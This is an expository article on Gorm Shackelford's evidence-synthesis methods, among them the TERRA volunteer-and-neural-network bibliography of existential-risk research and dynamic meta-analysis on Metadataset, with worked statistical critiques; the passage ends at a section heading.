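# Gorm Shackelford's evidence-synthesis and expert-elicitation methods applied to catastrophic risk

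## Evidence synthesis and Shackelford's route from farmland to existential risk

Gorm Shackelford is a conservation and agricultural scientist who works on evidence synthesis, the systematic collection and summary of what researchers know about a question. He first reviewed studies of how crops, soil and wildlife respond to different ways of farming. In the late 2010s, he began working on existential risk at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020) defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction or the collapse of human civilisation. The paper treats it together with global catastrophic risk, the risk of a global disaster, for which it sets a threshold of roughly 10 million deaths.

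Three of the methods Shackelford has used are relevant to the study of catastrophic risk. Systematic mapping sorts the literature on a subject into a searchable collection, and he led one such project at CSER, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). Dynamic meta-analysis lets users filter and weight the studies behind a statistical result. He built a website for it, Metadataset, but the paper on it contains no data on catastrophic risk. Structured expert elicitation follows a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements, to reduce bias. He ran one such exercise on Californian farmland and was one of many co-authors of exercises on biological security and Covid-19.

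### One question about compost

Suppose a farmer wants to know whether adding compost to the soil raises crop yields. Researchers have tested this in many places and on different crops, with different results, and there are several ways to turn those results into guidance for the farmer.

In a systematic review, the reviewers try to find all the evidence on that one question. They first state which databases and search terms they will use, and what a study must contain to be included (a comparison plot without compost, for example). Then they search, read the titles and abstracts, discard studies that fail the criteria, and extract the results from the rest. The farmer gets an answer and a record of how the reviewers reached it, which another team can use to repeat the search and check whether the first team missed or ignored inconvenient trials.

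A systematic map covers a much broader subject, such as farming practices in dry climates. The mappers search for all the research on it and classify each study by practice, outcome and place. Under compost, the farmer might find forty trials that measured yield, a dozen that measured water quality and none on pollinators. The mappers don't pool the results, so the farmer could not tell from the map whether compost works.

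A meta-analysis is a statistical method that combines the measured effects from several studies into one estimate. The common version weights each study by the inverse of its variance, so more precise studies count for more. If one trial found that compost raised yields by 20%, another found 5%, and the second estimate had a quarter of the variance of the first, the second would get four times the weight. The combined estimate would be (20 + 4 × 5) / 5, or 8%. A meta-analysis is often the last stage of a systematic review, but anyone can run one on a badly chosen set of studies, and the calculation will not show that they were badly chosen.

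Expert elicitation turns people's judgements into scores, probabilities or rankings. In *Evidence Synthesis as the Basis for Decision Analysis*, Shackelford, Kelsey and colleagues (2019) had a panel read summaries of the published trials and score each farming practice from 0 to 100 for its benefits, its harms and the certainty of the evidence. For the effect of compost on crop production, the median scores were 50, 10 and 75, which put compost in the category "likely to be beneficial". The panel members were told to judge only the summarised evidence, but elicitation doesn't require this restriction. Experts can also give a number when there are no trials at all, which none of the other three methods allows, and this is a large part of elicitation's appeal to people who study events that have never happened.

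### What it costs to review one thing at a time

An average systematic review in the environmental sciences takes about one person-year and costs £50,000 to £100,000, a figure that Shackelford, Kelsey and colleagues take from Haddaway and Westgate. Such a review may establish the effect of only one practice on one outcome.

Land managers seldom have such a narrow question. The Nature Conservancy, an American conservation charity, wanted to compare the effects of 20 farmland and rangeland practices in California on seven ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from land, such as crop production, pollination and clean water. That makes 140 possible questions, and a separate review for each would cost between £7 million and £14 million. Even one review per practice would cost £1 million to £2 million, and the first would be out of date by the time the last was finished.

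Subject-wide evidence synthesis avoids this. Reviewers cover all the interventions in a broad subject at once, so they need to read each publication only once. If a field trial of cover crops (plants grown mainly to protect the soil) measured both yield and nitrate leaching, they record both results in the same reading.

Staff at Conservation Evidence, a project at Cambridge, collect studies of conservation practices and summarise them in "synopses", each covering a whole subject such as bird conservation. According to ConservationBytes' *The Evidence Strikes Back* (2017), experts then use the summaries to score each practice on how well it works, how far the evidence can be trusted and what harm it might do. The scores place the practice in a colour-coded category that runs from "beneficial" to "likely to be ineffective or harmful". The project publishes the results on its website and in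 a book, *What Works in Conservation*, whose 2017 edition included chapters on bats, amphibians, forests and soil fertility. TABLE's *Free book by Cambridge researchers* lists several of the book's questions from the publisher's summary, including whether artificial roosts benefit bats and whether leaving field edges unsprayed helps wildlife.

The California synopsis, which Shackelford and four co-authors published in 2017, gives some idea of how much the approach saves. It covers 323 publications in 762 paragraphs, each describing one study of one practice's effect on one service. Writing it, assessing the evidence and building a web application for decision makers took about two person-years and cost about £125,000, with the assessors working unpaid. Shackelford, Kelsey and colleagues estimated that the same money would pay for perhaps two systematic reviews.

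Reading each paper only once explains just part of the saving. The synopsis has about 2.4 paragraphs per publication, so separate reviews would have meant reading the average included paper two or three times, nowhere near 140 times. Sharing one search among all the questions must have saved a good deal more. But some of the difference comes from a lower standard. Shackelford and his co-authors call the synopsis a collection of rapid reviews, not systematic ones, and count its lesser robustness as a weakness. Of the 91 combinations of practice and service that the panel assessed, 49 ended up under "unknown effectiveness". The money therefore paid partly for a list of gaps in the evidence, which is probably worth more to a research funder than to a farmer. As a compromise, they suggest reviewing everything quickly and keeping full systematic reviews for the practices where the evidence is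 complicated, controversial or inconclusive. That seems sensible for subjects other than farmland too.

### Shackelford's posts and his part in the papers

Shackelford was previously a professional portrait photographer, according to an undated biography from the Evidence Synthesis Hackathon, a series of events for people who build software for reviews. The biography also says that his academic training was not in computer programming, though he went on to write the web applications on which much of his later work depends.

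Shackelford completed a doctorate on farmland at the University of Leeds in 2014. In his thesis, *Biodiversity and ecosystem services* (Shackelford, 2014), he argued that clearing natural habitat around fields can harm the crops by removing the bees that pollinate them and the predators that eat their pests. In 2013, he was first author of a meta-analysis of how pollinators and those predators respond to farms and the landscapes around them. He therefore already knew how to pool studies when he arrived at Cambridge, where he reviewed evidence on sustainable agriculture for Conservation Evidence. A 2016 grant from The Nature Conservancy in California funded the farmland project and his work on it.

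Shackelford most likely worked at CSER from about 2017 and had left by the autumn of 2019, while continuing to collaborate with people there, though these dates have to be inferred from his work. He and his colleagues ran TERRA's first literature searches in 2017, and their paper includes results up to August 2018. He was the corresponding author when they submitted it in February 2019, and the published version lists CSER as the first of his three affiliations, alongside the Department of Zoology and the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College (BioRISC), which CSER described as "new" in the spring of 2019 in its *Six Month Report* (2019). The farmland decision paper, published in October 2019, lists him only under Zoology and BioRISC.

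CSER's own profile of him, also undated, fits this. It describes him as now a postdoctoral researcher in Zoology, working with CSER, Conservation Evidence and BioRISC to synthesise evidence on the management of invasive species. The topic suits all three, since invasive species are both a conservation problem and a biosecurity problem. The University of Cambridge Conservation Research Institute's *Who's Who*, from around 2020, lists him in the same post. The latest record of him is CSER's staff list from January 2025, where he appears among the alumni as "Former Research Associate". Many of the other alumni are still listed as research affiliates, but he is not, and the list gives no later post for him.

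Shackelford's role varied considerably from paper to paper. He is first author of the TERRA paper, the Metadataset paper and the farmland decision paper. According to the farmland paper's statement of contributions, he designed the research with three others and led the evidence assessment, the decision analysis and the writing. He also helped score the evidence in a synopsis whose writing he had led. CSER credits him with developing the method for TERRA. Many of his 23 co-authors on that paper qualified by screening publications, since anyone who assessed at least 500 could join the author list.

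Other people led the expert exercises closer to catastrophic risk. Luke Kemp, a CSER researcher and the second author on TERRA, led the one that produced 80 questions for UK biological security. Kemp is its first author and William Sutherland its last, with Shackelford in the long alphabetical list between them. Sutherland, a professor of conservation biology at Cambridge, led the Covid-19 "solution scans", which are lists of possible measures against the virus, and Shackelford is fifth or sixth author on those. Author order is weak evidence of who did what, but it doesn't suggest that Shackelford led any of these exercises.

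Sutherland also co-authored the TERRA paper and the farmland decision paper, co-edited *What Works in Conservation*, and sits on CSER's advisory board. The methods probably spread from conservation to existential risk as much because a few people were at the same university as because of any general argument for applying them there.

### The argument for reviewing existential risk

Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues begin from what they call the "synthesis gap", the gap between published research and the research that anyone has systematically reviewed, synthesised and used for decisions. Many fields have this gap, but they think it may be worse in existential risk studies. Although the field is young (CSER dates only from 2012), the relevant research is much older and is scattered through artificial intelligence, biosecurity, climate science, ecology and philosophy, where researchers may never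 have used the words "existential risk". Bibliographies of the field existed before TERRA. According to Shackelford and his co-authors, none of them used a transparent search strategy with clearly stated criteria for inclusion, so readers could not tell what the compilers had left out, or why.

They also argue that evidence is needed because bad decisions can do serious harm. In medicine they can kill patients, and in wildlife conservation they can drive a species extinct. With existential risks the consequences could be disastrous on a far larger scale, and governments will have to choose between interventions in the near future whether or not anyone has read the literature. High stakes are a good reason to want evidence but a weaker reason to expect a review to find any, since they don't increase the number of studies. The paper gives two examples of questions for a systematic review: what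 a drug does to a disease, and what impacts a risk is likely to have on human civilisation. Doctors can test the drug in a trial, but there is no comparable test for the risk, so reviewers would have to work from models, historical analogies and arguments.

Shackelford and his co-authors deal with this in part by widening the meaning of "evidence" to any information that could support a decision, explicitly including philosophical arguments as well as scientific data. Reviews in medicine and conservation do not normally count arguments as evidence. Shackelford's own California synopsis gave a paragraph to each study that quantitatively tested the effect of a practice. Under the wider definition, a collection can include both a paper on the value of the future lives that human extinction would prevent and a calculation of the odds of an asteroid impact.

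Counting philosophical arguments as evidence is harmless in a bibliography, and most likely right, because people who make decisions about extinction rely on such arguments. But a meta-analysis needs a measured effect and an estimate of its variance, and a philosophical argument has neither. The usual checks on study quality, such as whether there was a control group, also don't help a reviewer tell a good argument from a bad one. The wide definition of evidence therefore suits mapping much better than it suits the methods meant to follow it.

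Near the end of the paper, which an anthology reprinted in 2024, Shackelford and colleagues imagine a "Doomsday Database" of all the available evidence on the probability and impact of each class of risk, which people could use to compare the risks and set priorities. They concede that it is difficult to see how to get there from a crowdsourced bibliography, but they cite Conservation Evidence as a sign that databases on this scale are possible. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because most entries in a Doomsday Database would concern events that nobody has observed. Conservation Evidence records the measured results of things people have done many times, such as putting up bat boxes or spreading compost.

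## Mapping existential risk research with volunteers and machine learning

TERRA is an attempt to find the evidence needed to compare existential risks, but not to make the comparison. Its software searches a database of academic publications, volunteers judge whether the results are relevant, and a neural network trained on their judgements predicts which papers in each new month's search are relevant.

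### A subject with no settled name

A search for research on a crop is much easier to write than one for research on existential risk. Shackelford also worked on a systematic map of research on cassava, a starchy root that about 800 million people eat. The protocol, *Cassava farming practices and their agricultural and environmental impacts* (Shackelford, Haddaway and colleagues, 2018), needed only the word "cassava" and four synonyms, such as "manioc". The map is the closest thing in agriculture to a precedent for TERRA, though the two projects ran at the same time. The cassava team searched in December 2017, the year of TERRA's first searches, and published the finished map in 2023.

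No single keyword finds the literature on existential risk in the way that "cassava" finds research on that crop, so Shackelford and colleagues built a list of keywords. They started from the Global Challenges Bibliography, which lists publications up to 2013 and is an appendix to a 2015 report on 12 risks to civilisation. They searched Scopus, a database made up mainly of journal articles, for the bibliography's keywords and compared the results with the bibliography. When the search missed a listed publication that was in Scopus, they added a keyword that would find it, unless every candidate was too general. The final list had 29 words and phrases, from "existential risk" to "doom", which they searched for in titles, abstracts and keywords. They also searched reference lists for eight of the more specific phrases, so a paper can turn up because it cites a work with "human extinction" in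 the title.

This procedure tunes the search to what an earlier team had already collected, and it can't show how many relevant papers both teams missed. Some of the search phrases also returned many irrelevant papers. For a report published by CSER (2020), Stefan Haselwimmer plotted the search results so that papers with similar wording lay close together. One dense cluster held 1,050 articles on cell biology and cancer, none of which had been judged to be about existential risk by more than one reviewer. The main cause was the phrase "survival of human", which also matches "survival of human cancer cells". Haselwimmer showed that a simple filter for papers containing both this phrase and a word such as "cancer" or "apoptosis" would remove 494 papers without losing any that reviewers had confirmed. TERRA had no such filter at the time, and the phrase remains among the search terms on CSER's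 methods page.

### What the volunteers and the network do

Anyone could volunteer, and CSER recruited people through social media, its website and a workshop at a Cambridge conference in April 2018. In the web application, each volunteer sees titles and abstracts in random order, to reduce bias, and judges whether each publication is relevant.

A publication qualifies only if it deals explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of an existential or global catastrophic risk. A paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone would be included, but not one on the geological evidence of a past impact, even though someone estimating that probability might well need it. Papers on climate change qualify only if they concern a global catastrophe. Works on art, fiction or religion are excluded, which is important because the search terms include "apocalypse"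 and "doomsday".

Volunteers also tag each relevant paper with the risks it discusses, choosing from ten classes such as artificial intelligence, biotechnology and cosmic disaster. The full classification has 15 classes, but TERRA has no tags for five of them, including totalitarianism and toxic pollution.

TERRA doesn't require anyone to read the full papers, and the cassava map suggests how much difference this makes. For *A systematic map of cassava farming practices*, Hood, Shackelford and colleagues (2023) screened 20,380 records after removing duplicates and found 5,020 that looked relevant from the title and abstract. They obtained 3,515 of these in full and kept 1,599. They rejected more than half of the papers they read in full, some because they reported no numerical results, which TERRA wouldn't require. Even so, TERRA's bibliography probably contains many papers that a reviewer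 would discard after reading them.

Shackelford and colleagues excluded publications without abstracts, then trained the neural network on a random 80% of the rest and kept the other 20% for testing. The network takes the first 200 words of an abstract, which is about the average length, and turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its relationship to the other words. A further layer combines these numbers into a probability that the paper is relevant. The team tested the network by comparing its predictions with the human labels on the remaining 20%.

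Each month the software repeats the keyword search, and the network scores the new papers. Participants receive an email listing the papers it predicts are relevant, but a paper enters the bibliography only after at least one person has assessed it. CSER's *About* page describes this second human check as quality control, since the algorithm is not perfect. CSER lists unchecked predictions separately.

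By 31 August 2018, the database held 12,635 publications. Fifty-one people had assessed 10,001 of them, of which 2,313 (23%) were judged relevant by at least one person. Nineteen people did most of the assessing, with at least 500 publications each, and eight of them worked at CSER.

### How far the volunteers agreed

At least two people assessed 5,961 of the publications. Of these, 1,722 were judged relevant by at least one assessor, but only 628 by two or more. None of their assessors judged the other 4,239 relevant.

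Shackelford and colleagues report agreement of 56% and 87%, and the unanimous rejections account for the whole difference. The 56% is the average over the 1,722 papers with at least one vote in favour. Each rejected paper scores 100%, so adding them gives

(1,722 × 0.56 + 4,239) / 5,961 = 0.87.

Both figures overstate the agreement. An even split among assessors counts as 50% agreement, not zero, so 56% means that they were split almost evenly on whether a paper was relevant. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. When most papers are irrelevant, two people who each apply that label to most papers at random will still agree more often than not.

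The usual correction for chance agreement is a statistic called kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. For the cassava map, a second person rechecked 2,038 titles and abstracts and agreed with Shackelford on 89% of them. About a quarter of the records passed at this stage, and two people who each passed a quarter at random would agree about 63% of the time. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63), or 0.70. Hood and colleagues report 0.69, which is above the threshold of 0.6 set in the protocol.

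TERRA has no published kappa, but its totals allow a rough comparison with chance. Of the 4,040 publications assessed by only one person, 591 (about 15%) were judged relevant. Two volunteers who each picked 15% of papers at random would disagree about a quarter of the time. Since TERRA counts a split as half agreement, they would score about 87%, the same as the real volunteers.

The volunteers evidently shared some idea of relevance, although the 87% figure is not evidence of it. If pairs of people had picked papers at random, about 130 papers would have received two votes in favour, but 628 did. Some papers had more than two assessors, so the number expected by chance should be higher, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

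Agreement also varied by class of risk. It was highest for papers on biotechnology, at 74%, and significantly above the average for artificial intelligence, climate change, cosmic disasters and natural biological disasters. It did not differ significantly from the average for war and terrorism, ecosystem failure, geological disasters, system failure and other technologies. Shackelford and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more central to how people define the field, in which case researchers should beware of neglecting the others. They also suggest that those risks may stand out because they are bigger, or that the pattern may reflect who volunteered, since the participants were not a random sample of researchers. Eight of the 19 most active assessors were at one centre, which makes this last explanation hard to dismiss, but the data can't separate it from the other two.

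Many of the disagreements probably arose because volunteers included papers too readily. Their instructions were to skip a paper if they were uncertain and to lean towards including it if they were ambivalent. CSER's *Key concepts* later reported that participants could be too permissive, especially at first, because they didn't want to exclude something that another person might find relevant. CSER has since clarified the criteria and removed some of the false positives by hand.

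### How much reading the network saves

The network gives each paper a probability of being relevant, and humans look only at papers above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of relevant papers that the network selects) but lowers precision (the share of selected papers that are relevant). Shackelford and colleagues set three thresholds, aiming for recall of 95%, 75% and 50%, and applied them to the 2,758 publications that nobody had assessed by late August 2018.

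| Model | Recall | Precision | Papers left to read, of 2,758 | Relevant papers expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall model, a reviewer would read 46% of the abstracts and miss about 4% of the relevant papers. This reduction in reading is within the 30–70% range that earlier studies of text mining found. The reviewer would save a smaller share of time than of abstracts, because people can reject many irrelevant papers at a glance. The low-recall model leaves very little to read but misses half of the relevant papers, so it might suit a monthly email but not a systematic review.

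As a check, the team estimated how many of the 2,758 papers were relevant. Among papers with two or more assessors, 11% had at least two votes in favour. Applying that rate to all the papers gives 303, almost exactly the 305 that the high-recall model should find. The match depends on requiring two votes. If one vote is enough, the rate is 23%, and the same calculation, which the paper does not include, gives about 640.

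The fairer rate depends on the label the network learned from, which the paper doesn't define. The unrounded percentages fit a test set with 146 relevant papers, of which the three models found 140, 110 and 73. The whole test set would have had about 2,000 papers, or somewhat fewer without those that lacked abstracts. If one vote had been enough to make a paper relevant, up to 460 of them should have been relevant. The network therefore probably learned from a stricter label, so 11% is the more sensible rate.

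That keeps the check valid but creates a difficulty for reviewers. Shackelford and colleagues say that a systematic reviewer would presumably have to consider every paper that at least one person had accepted, but they give no recall figure for that larger set. The 96% is also imprecise, because with 146 relevant papers in the test, sampling error alone would allow a range of about 91% to 98%.

Shackelford and his colleagues think the network works well as a recommendation engine and may be useful for rapid reviews, where speed matters more than completeness. They expect it to matter less in the long term, because many volunteers could read everything over many years. That could change if a better algorithm or training set improved both precision and recall. CSER's later guidance mentions some evidence that large language models could improve both, but adds that it may be "too soon" to adopt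 them.

A language model would probably do better than TERRA's network because it can be given the inclusion criteria, whereas the network had to infer relevance from a few thousand labelled abstracts. Measuring the improvement would be difficult because the volunteers split almost evenly on papers that at least one of them accepted, so even a model that applied the criteria perfectly would often contradict their labels. A fair test would need papers whose relevance several experts had settled through discussion, as the cassava team settled its disagreements.

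### What TERRA misses, and who has used it

TERRA's most serious limitation is probably that it searches only one database. Shackelford and colleagues chose Scopus because it was the only one their software could query automatically, and they hoped to add others. Scopus covers few books, so it lacks popular works such as Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*. The researchers recommend using TERRA together with bibliographies compiled by hand. Another limitation was that 21% of the search results had not been assessed as of August 2018.

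Shackelford and his colleagues acknowledge that volunteers' expertise was uneven, but argue that they were unlikely to miss relevant papers through ignorance, because they were told to include any they doubted, and that they would learn about the field as they worked. The first argument is reasonable about omissions but doesn't address false positives, which CSER later had to clean up.

TERRA continued after Shackelford left CSER. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* lists 17 monthly updates, the last from January 2021, each with two to 21 papers, few enough for a researcher to keep up with. The searches continued after that, since CSER's *All publications* list includes a 2024 article on preventing nuclear war. In November 2025, the home page, CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, still described the monthly updates as running "to today". It is unclear whether they have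 continued through 2026.

There is little evidence that other researchers have used the TERRA database. The editors of the anthology that reprinted the TERRA paper note that the database contributed to the research for one other chapter. A bibliometric review of the field also used TERRA's data to check a trend.

### Other ways of mapping the same ground

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) did not use volunteer labelling for that review, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. Their team included two of TERRA's authors, Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for only two phrases, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", but searched the full text where they could. This gave 3,437 documents. They then used software to group the documents, treating two as similar if they cited the same works.

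The researchers read the titles and abstracts in each group and discarded groups that most of them considered off-topic, such as one in which "existential risk" referred to a patient's illness. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics, and food security.

Judging groups of papers takes far less work than judging each paper, and the groups show which researchers draw on the same literature, which TERRA doesn't attempt. However, discarding a group also discards any relevant papers in it. Because the search is narrow, nuclear war does not form a cluster, though researchers have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. Many of them have probably never used either search phrase. Jehn and colleagues say that they cover research that uses the terms, and that the relevant literature is much larger. TERRA's longer list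 of keywords is better suited to finding it.

They found that output grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and that the papers TERRA's volunteers had accepted show the same overall trend. This partly corroborates the finding, but both searches include the phrase "existential risk", so any distortion from the phrase's growing popularity would affect both. Shackelford and colleagues had also found that the number of search results was rising faster than the number of relevant ones, so each relevant paper took more reading to find. They call the growth exponential, although the curves they fitted are quadratic.

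The AI Risk Repository collects risks instead of papers. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, classified 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks in two ways. One classification records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the AI is deployed. The other sorts the risks into seven areas, from discrimination to weapons development. The December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

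*The AI risk repository* has rules for inclusion that are almost the reverse of TERRA's. An earlier version (2024) excluded documents that covered only one category of risk, and the team disclosed that it added this rule after registering its protocol. The rule makes sense for comparing classifications, but it excludes specialised papers that examine one danger in detail.

In *Solving the Right Problem*, the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute are collecting "threat models", accounts of the causal steps by which AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. They first searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post their work, then asked experts to send in missing material, including blog posts and book chapters. They were still gathering documents in May 2026.

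A document qualifies only if it develops a threat model or a way of classifying threat models, rather than just citing someone else's. The organisers ask contributors to lean towards inclusion, as TERRA did, but their team screens every suggestion against the full criteria. A collection that includes blog posts should also cover arguments that a Scopus search would miss, which is important because researchers often discuss this subject outside journals.

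## Dynamic meta-analysis on Metadataset and the data it needs

TERRA can show a reader which risks researchers have written about, but it doesn't combine their results. Meta-analysis does combine results, usually into one average across all the places and conditions studied, but that average can be wrong for any particular place or condition.

*Dynamic meta-analysis* (Shackelford, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of conservation agriculture, a way of farming that disturbs the soil as little as possible. An earlier meta-analysis found that it helped in hotter, drier climates but not in colder, wetter ones. Even results split by climate may not help a farmer who wants to know about a particular country, soil and crop. A journal article has no room for every such combination, and its authors can't know which one a reader will need.

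They address this by letting readers do the splitting on Metadataset, which Shackelford built as a proof of concept. The software recalculates the result each time a user changes the filters or weights.

The website mainly addresses whether an intervention would have the same effect somewhere else, which the paper calls transferability. Users have to judge for themselves whether people there could carry it out. For example, conservation agriculture may not be feasible without herbicides or seed drills.

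Kovaka (2022) writes in *Meta-Analysis and Conservation Science* that philosophers have mostly discussed meta-analysis in medicine, where they ask whether it is the best kind of evidence. She argues that conservation raises further puzzles. Local relevance seems to be one of them, since a pooled estimate can be the best available evidence about the average field but poor evidence about a particular one.

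### From field trials to a local estimate

The user first picks an intervention and an outcome. The outcome can be narrow, such as nitrate leaching, or broad, such as "soil". For a broad outcome, the user also has to say whether an increase in each measurement is good or bad. The user then chooses filters, such as country, crop type or irrigation.

Users can get a result for the chosen conditions by subgroup analysis or meta-regression. Subgroup analysis uses only the studies that pass the filters. Meta-regression fits a model to all the studies, with the filters as explanatory variables, and uses it to predict the effect under the chosen conditions. Meta-regression draws on more data, so its estimates are often more precise, but they depend on the model being right.

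Either way, the software needs an effect and a variance for each comparison. The effect is the log response ratio:

L = ln(outcome with the intervention / outcome without it)

If a field yields 8.7 tonnes with cover crops and 10 tonnes without, the ratio is 0.87 and L is −0.139. Taking the logarithm puts gains and losses on the same scale, so a halving (−0.69) cancels a doubling (+0.69).

The variance is harder to get, because many papers don't report the standard errors and sample sizes that the usual formula requires. Metadataset can work backwards from the P value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the intervention had no effect. Each P value corresponds to a Z value, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. The standard error is therefore the size of L divided by Z, and the variance is its square:

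v = (L/Z)²

For a ratio of 0.87 and a P value of 0.025, Z is 2.24 and v is about 0.0039. The software uses a P value of 0.025 for results described only as "significant" and 0.525 for those described only as "non-significant". Users can change these values or switch the approximation off.

Because v depends on the square of L, this approximation makes a trial that found almost no effect look extremely precise. A ratio of 0.99 reported as "non-significant" gets a variance of about 0.00025, so weighting by inverse variance alone would give that trial about 15 times the weight of the one with a significant 13% loss. Metadataset's model reduces this imbalance by also allowing for real variation between studies, but the approximation still gives extra weight to results close to zero.

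Next, the user can rate each study's relevance from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Shackelford and colleagues call this recalibration, following work by Kneale and colleagues on public health. In the simplest case, where the studies are independent, each study's weight is its relevance divided by its variance. In the earlier compost example, one trial found a 20% gain and another, with four times the weight, found 5%, so the weighted average was 8%. If the user gives the second trial a relevance of 0.5, its weight falls from 4 to 2 and the average rises to (20 + 2 × 5) / 3, or 10%.

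Shackelford and colleagues found similar tools in medicine and psychology, but none offered recalibration, and they describe their own version as provisional. Finally, the user varies the assumptions, such as how the software handles missing variances, to see whether the result holds.

### Mustard on Californian farms

The paper demonstrates this with data from an earlier meta-analysis, also led by Shackelford, of cover crops in Mediterranean climates. A hypothetical user wants to know about brassicas, such as mustard, as winter cover crops on irrigated farms in California. Brassicas might cause problems because, unlike legumes, they don't add nitrogen to the soil, and they release chemicals that can harm the next crop.

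| Analysis | Data | Change in crop yield | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cover crops | 316 data points, 38 publications | 0% (4% lower to 4% higher) | 0.98 |
| Brassicas, US, irrigated | 14 data points, 2 publications | 13% lower (30% lower to 9% higher) | 0.24 |
| Meta-regression with the same filters | All the data | 9% lower (12% to 5% lower) | < 0.0001 |
| Brassicas, US, irrigation filter removed | 30 data points, 3 publications | Lower, size not given | 0.0436 |
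| The same, with one study at half weight | 30 data points, 3 publications | 17% lower | 0.0224 |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and by convention a P value below 0.05 counts as significant. The user removed the irrigation filter because the website displayed a warning that irrigation was not in the best-fitting regression model. The study given half weight was on tomatoes, and the user cared mainly about grains and pulses.

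The paper is inconsistent about the last row. Its text describes removing the irrigation filter and then choosing weights for three studies, on maize, tomatoes and beans, but its summary table gives the 17% loss as a result for irrigated crops. The text is probably right, because only two publications passed the irrigation filter. The paper's conclusion is about brassicas on irrigated fields, but at least 16 of the 30 data points behind the significant subgroup result did not pass the filter, so they were not recorded as irrigated.

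The subgroup result became significant only after the user dropped one of the conditions they had set out to study. Shackelford and colleagues warn that P values become hard to interpret when a user runs many analyses with different filters, a problem known as data dredging. Five independent tests of an intervention that does nothing would give at least one significant result about 23% of the time. The user's tests shared most of their data, so the figure here would be lower, but a P value of 0.0436 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard correction for five tests would require a value below 0.01, and neither of the last two subgroup results would pass.

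The meta-regression would pass easily. It also involved a search, because the software fits every combination of the filters and their pairwise interactions and keeps the best model. With three filters there are 18 such models, if an interaction can enter only alongside both of its variables. A P value below 0.0001 survives a correction for that search as well. The estimates for brassicas are also all in the same direction, and there was a biological reason to expect a loss before anyone applied a filter. Brassicas probably do reduce yields in these data, but three publications are too few to estimate the reduction precisely, and whether irrigation changes the effect is still unclear.

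Shackelford and colleagues suggest that protocols could require users to choose filters in advance and limit the number of analyses. They leave the details to future work with the people who would use the website, and acknowledge that exploring data may need looser rules than making a decision. A strict protocol would have stopped their own example at the second row, unless the user had planned the meta-regression too.

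They also reply that people will misuse the data whatever the rules, but that the alternatives could be worse if decision makers ignore evidence because it doesn't seem relevant to them. This defence is reasonable when the user has no stake in the answer. It is much weaker for someone with a political agenda, who can run the analysis ten ways, report the most convenient version and call it evidence-based. The paper calls this cherry picking. Published protocols would help most here, provided the website also recorded every analysis a user ran.

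### Six weeks to plan for an invasive grass

Metadataset was tested in practice in January 2023, when the Chinese government announced that it would remove 90% of an invasive plant, smooth cordgrass, from the country's east coast by 2025. Coastal provinces had six weeks to produce plans. Sam Reynolds, who maintains Metadataset, writes in a blog post that Bo Li, a cordgrass expert at Fudan University, asked the team for a summary of the evidence, and that their first attempt at the meta-analysis took less than an hour (Reynolds, in *How do you solve a problem like Spartina?*).

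The work was quick because Shengyu Wang, a master's student in Li's laboratory, had already done the slow part, screening more than 8,000 papers and reports. Wang found 116 relevant studies, with over 3,000 comparisons between treated and untreated plots. The team could then separate the Chinese studies from the rest and check for unintended effects on native wildlife. A panel of experts checked the results and added case studies and practical advice, since a meta-analysis doesn't cover the politics or feasibility of removing a plant. Li presented the report at a government meeting on technical guidance, though Reynolds doesn't say whether it changed the guidance.

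Wang, Martin and colleagues, including Shackelford, later reported in *A global synthesis of the effectiveness and ecological impacts of management interventions* (2023) that integrated control was the most efficient way to manage cordgrass and its relatives.

He, Li and Wang also co-wrote *Flexible synthesis can deliver more tailored and timely evidence* (Martin, Christie and colleagues, 2023), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The article used a broader name, "flexible synthesis", and emphasized timeliness as well as local relevance, which had been the main argument for dynamic meta-analysis in 2021. The cordgrass review supports the claim about speed, but only for subjects where someone has already extracted the data.

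### The Doomsday Database

The TERRA paper's "Doomsday Database" would be far more ambitious. Shackelford and colleagues thought people could use it to rank risks by probability and impact, and also to find risks that threaten the same system, such as the food supply, or that spread in similar ways, as viruses and self-copying software do, so that those risks could be managed together.

Shackelford and his co-authors admitted that it was hard to see how to achieve this, and the obstacle they discussed was the volume of research. The literature on some risks, such as climate change, had proved too large to catalogue in the earlier Global Challenges Bibliography, which is one reason TERRA covers only research on existential risk in general. If a single database proves impossible, Shackelford and colleagues suggest building one for each narrower topic, such as artificial intelligence.

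There is no sign that any data on catastrophic risk ever went into Metadataset. In 2021, it covered agriculture and invasive species. The developers planned to add other subjects, but their paper doesn't cite the TERRA paper or mention existential risk. In a 2023 account, Reynolds described Metadataset's focus as invasive species.

The *Database of existential risk estimates*, which its compiler introduced on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to a Doomsday Database. It collects probabilities that people have put on extinction and similar outcomes. Most are judgements, and many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's numbers. Treating them as independent measurements in a meta-analysis would make the result look far more certain than it is.

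*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a chapter in the anthology that reprinted the TERRA paper, collects estimates of this kind and warns that some don't specify how severe the event would be. Those estimates give a likelihood but no impact, and an entry in the Doomsday Database would need both.

### Why relevance weights can't replace missing observations

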